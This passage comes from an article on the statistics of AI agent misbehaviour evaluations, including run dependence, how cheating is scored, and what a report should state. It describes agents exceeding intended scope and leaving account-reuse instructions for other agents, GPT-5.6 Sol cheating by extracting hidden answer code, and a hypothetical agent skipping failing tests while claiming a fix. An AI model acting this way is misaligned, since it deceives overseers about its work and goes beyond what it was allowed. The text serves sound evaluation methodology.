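| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 |

Even the count of runs overstates the evidence, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 cases were "not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test assumes independent runs, so that figure shouldn't be trusted here.

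In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain all the misbehaviour. Separate rates for runs with faulty and correct prompts would be more informative than the overall rate of 8%.

Runs are also dependent, though more mildly, when a team runs each of several prompts many times, because runs of the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If each prompt has m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs give about as much information about the overall rate as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ten prompts, four runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 40 runs give about as much information as 16 independent ones.

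The treatment of awkward runs can matter even more than the unit of counting. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

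| Cheating attempts scored as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour was the same. The figure measures how well the model completes tasks in the intended way if cheating counts as failure, and how well it gets a passing mark by any means if cheating counts as success. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so a team with different prompts might get a different cheating rate and a different horizon.

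### What a report should state

To reproduce a finding, someone needs to know the behaviour, the conditions and the frequency, with enough detail to repeat the count. Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers report model versions, settings, session traces, prompts, the system around the model, and how they checked a model's labels against human judgement. They cite research in which changing only the formatting of a prompt changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They also cite a review of 72 papers on security and software engineering, all of which had at least one methodological problem specific to language models. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems.

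For the skipped-test example, an adequate report could look like this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Model name requested and returned, dates, settings, harness version, full prompt and tools; repository restored before every run |
| Runs | 60 fresh runs, a number chosen in advance; none excluded, and the run that led to the discovery not counted |
| Rule for a match | The failing test did not run in the agent's last test run, and the final message claims a fix without saying so |
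| Unit | One run, however many tests the agent skipped in it |
| Labelling | A model judge, checked against two people on separate runs from the same agent; sensitivity 0.93, specificity 0.95 |
| Result | 9 of 60 runs flagged (15%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 26%); corrected rate 11% |

Applying the same correction to the ends of the interval gives a range of about 4% to 24%, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If another team reads 20 fresh runs and finds no case, it hasn't refuted the report, because that would happen about 10% of the time at a true rate of 11% and 44% of the time at a true rate of 4%.
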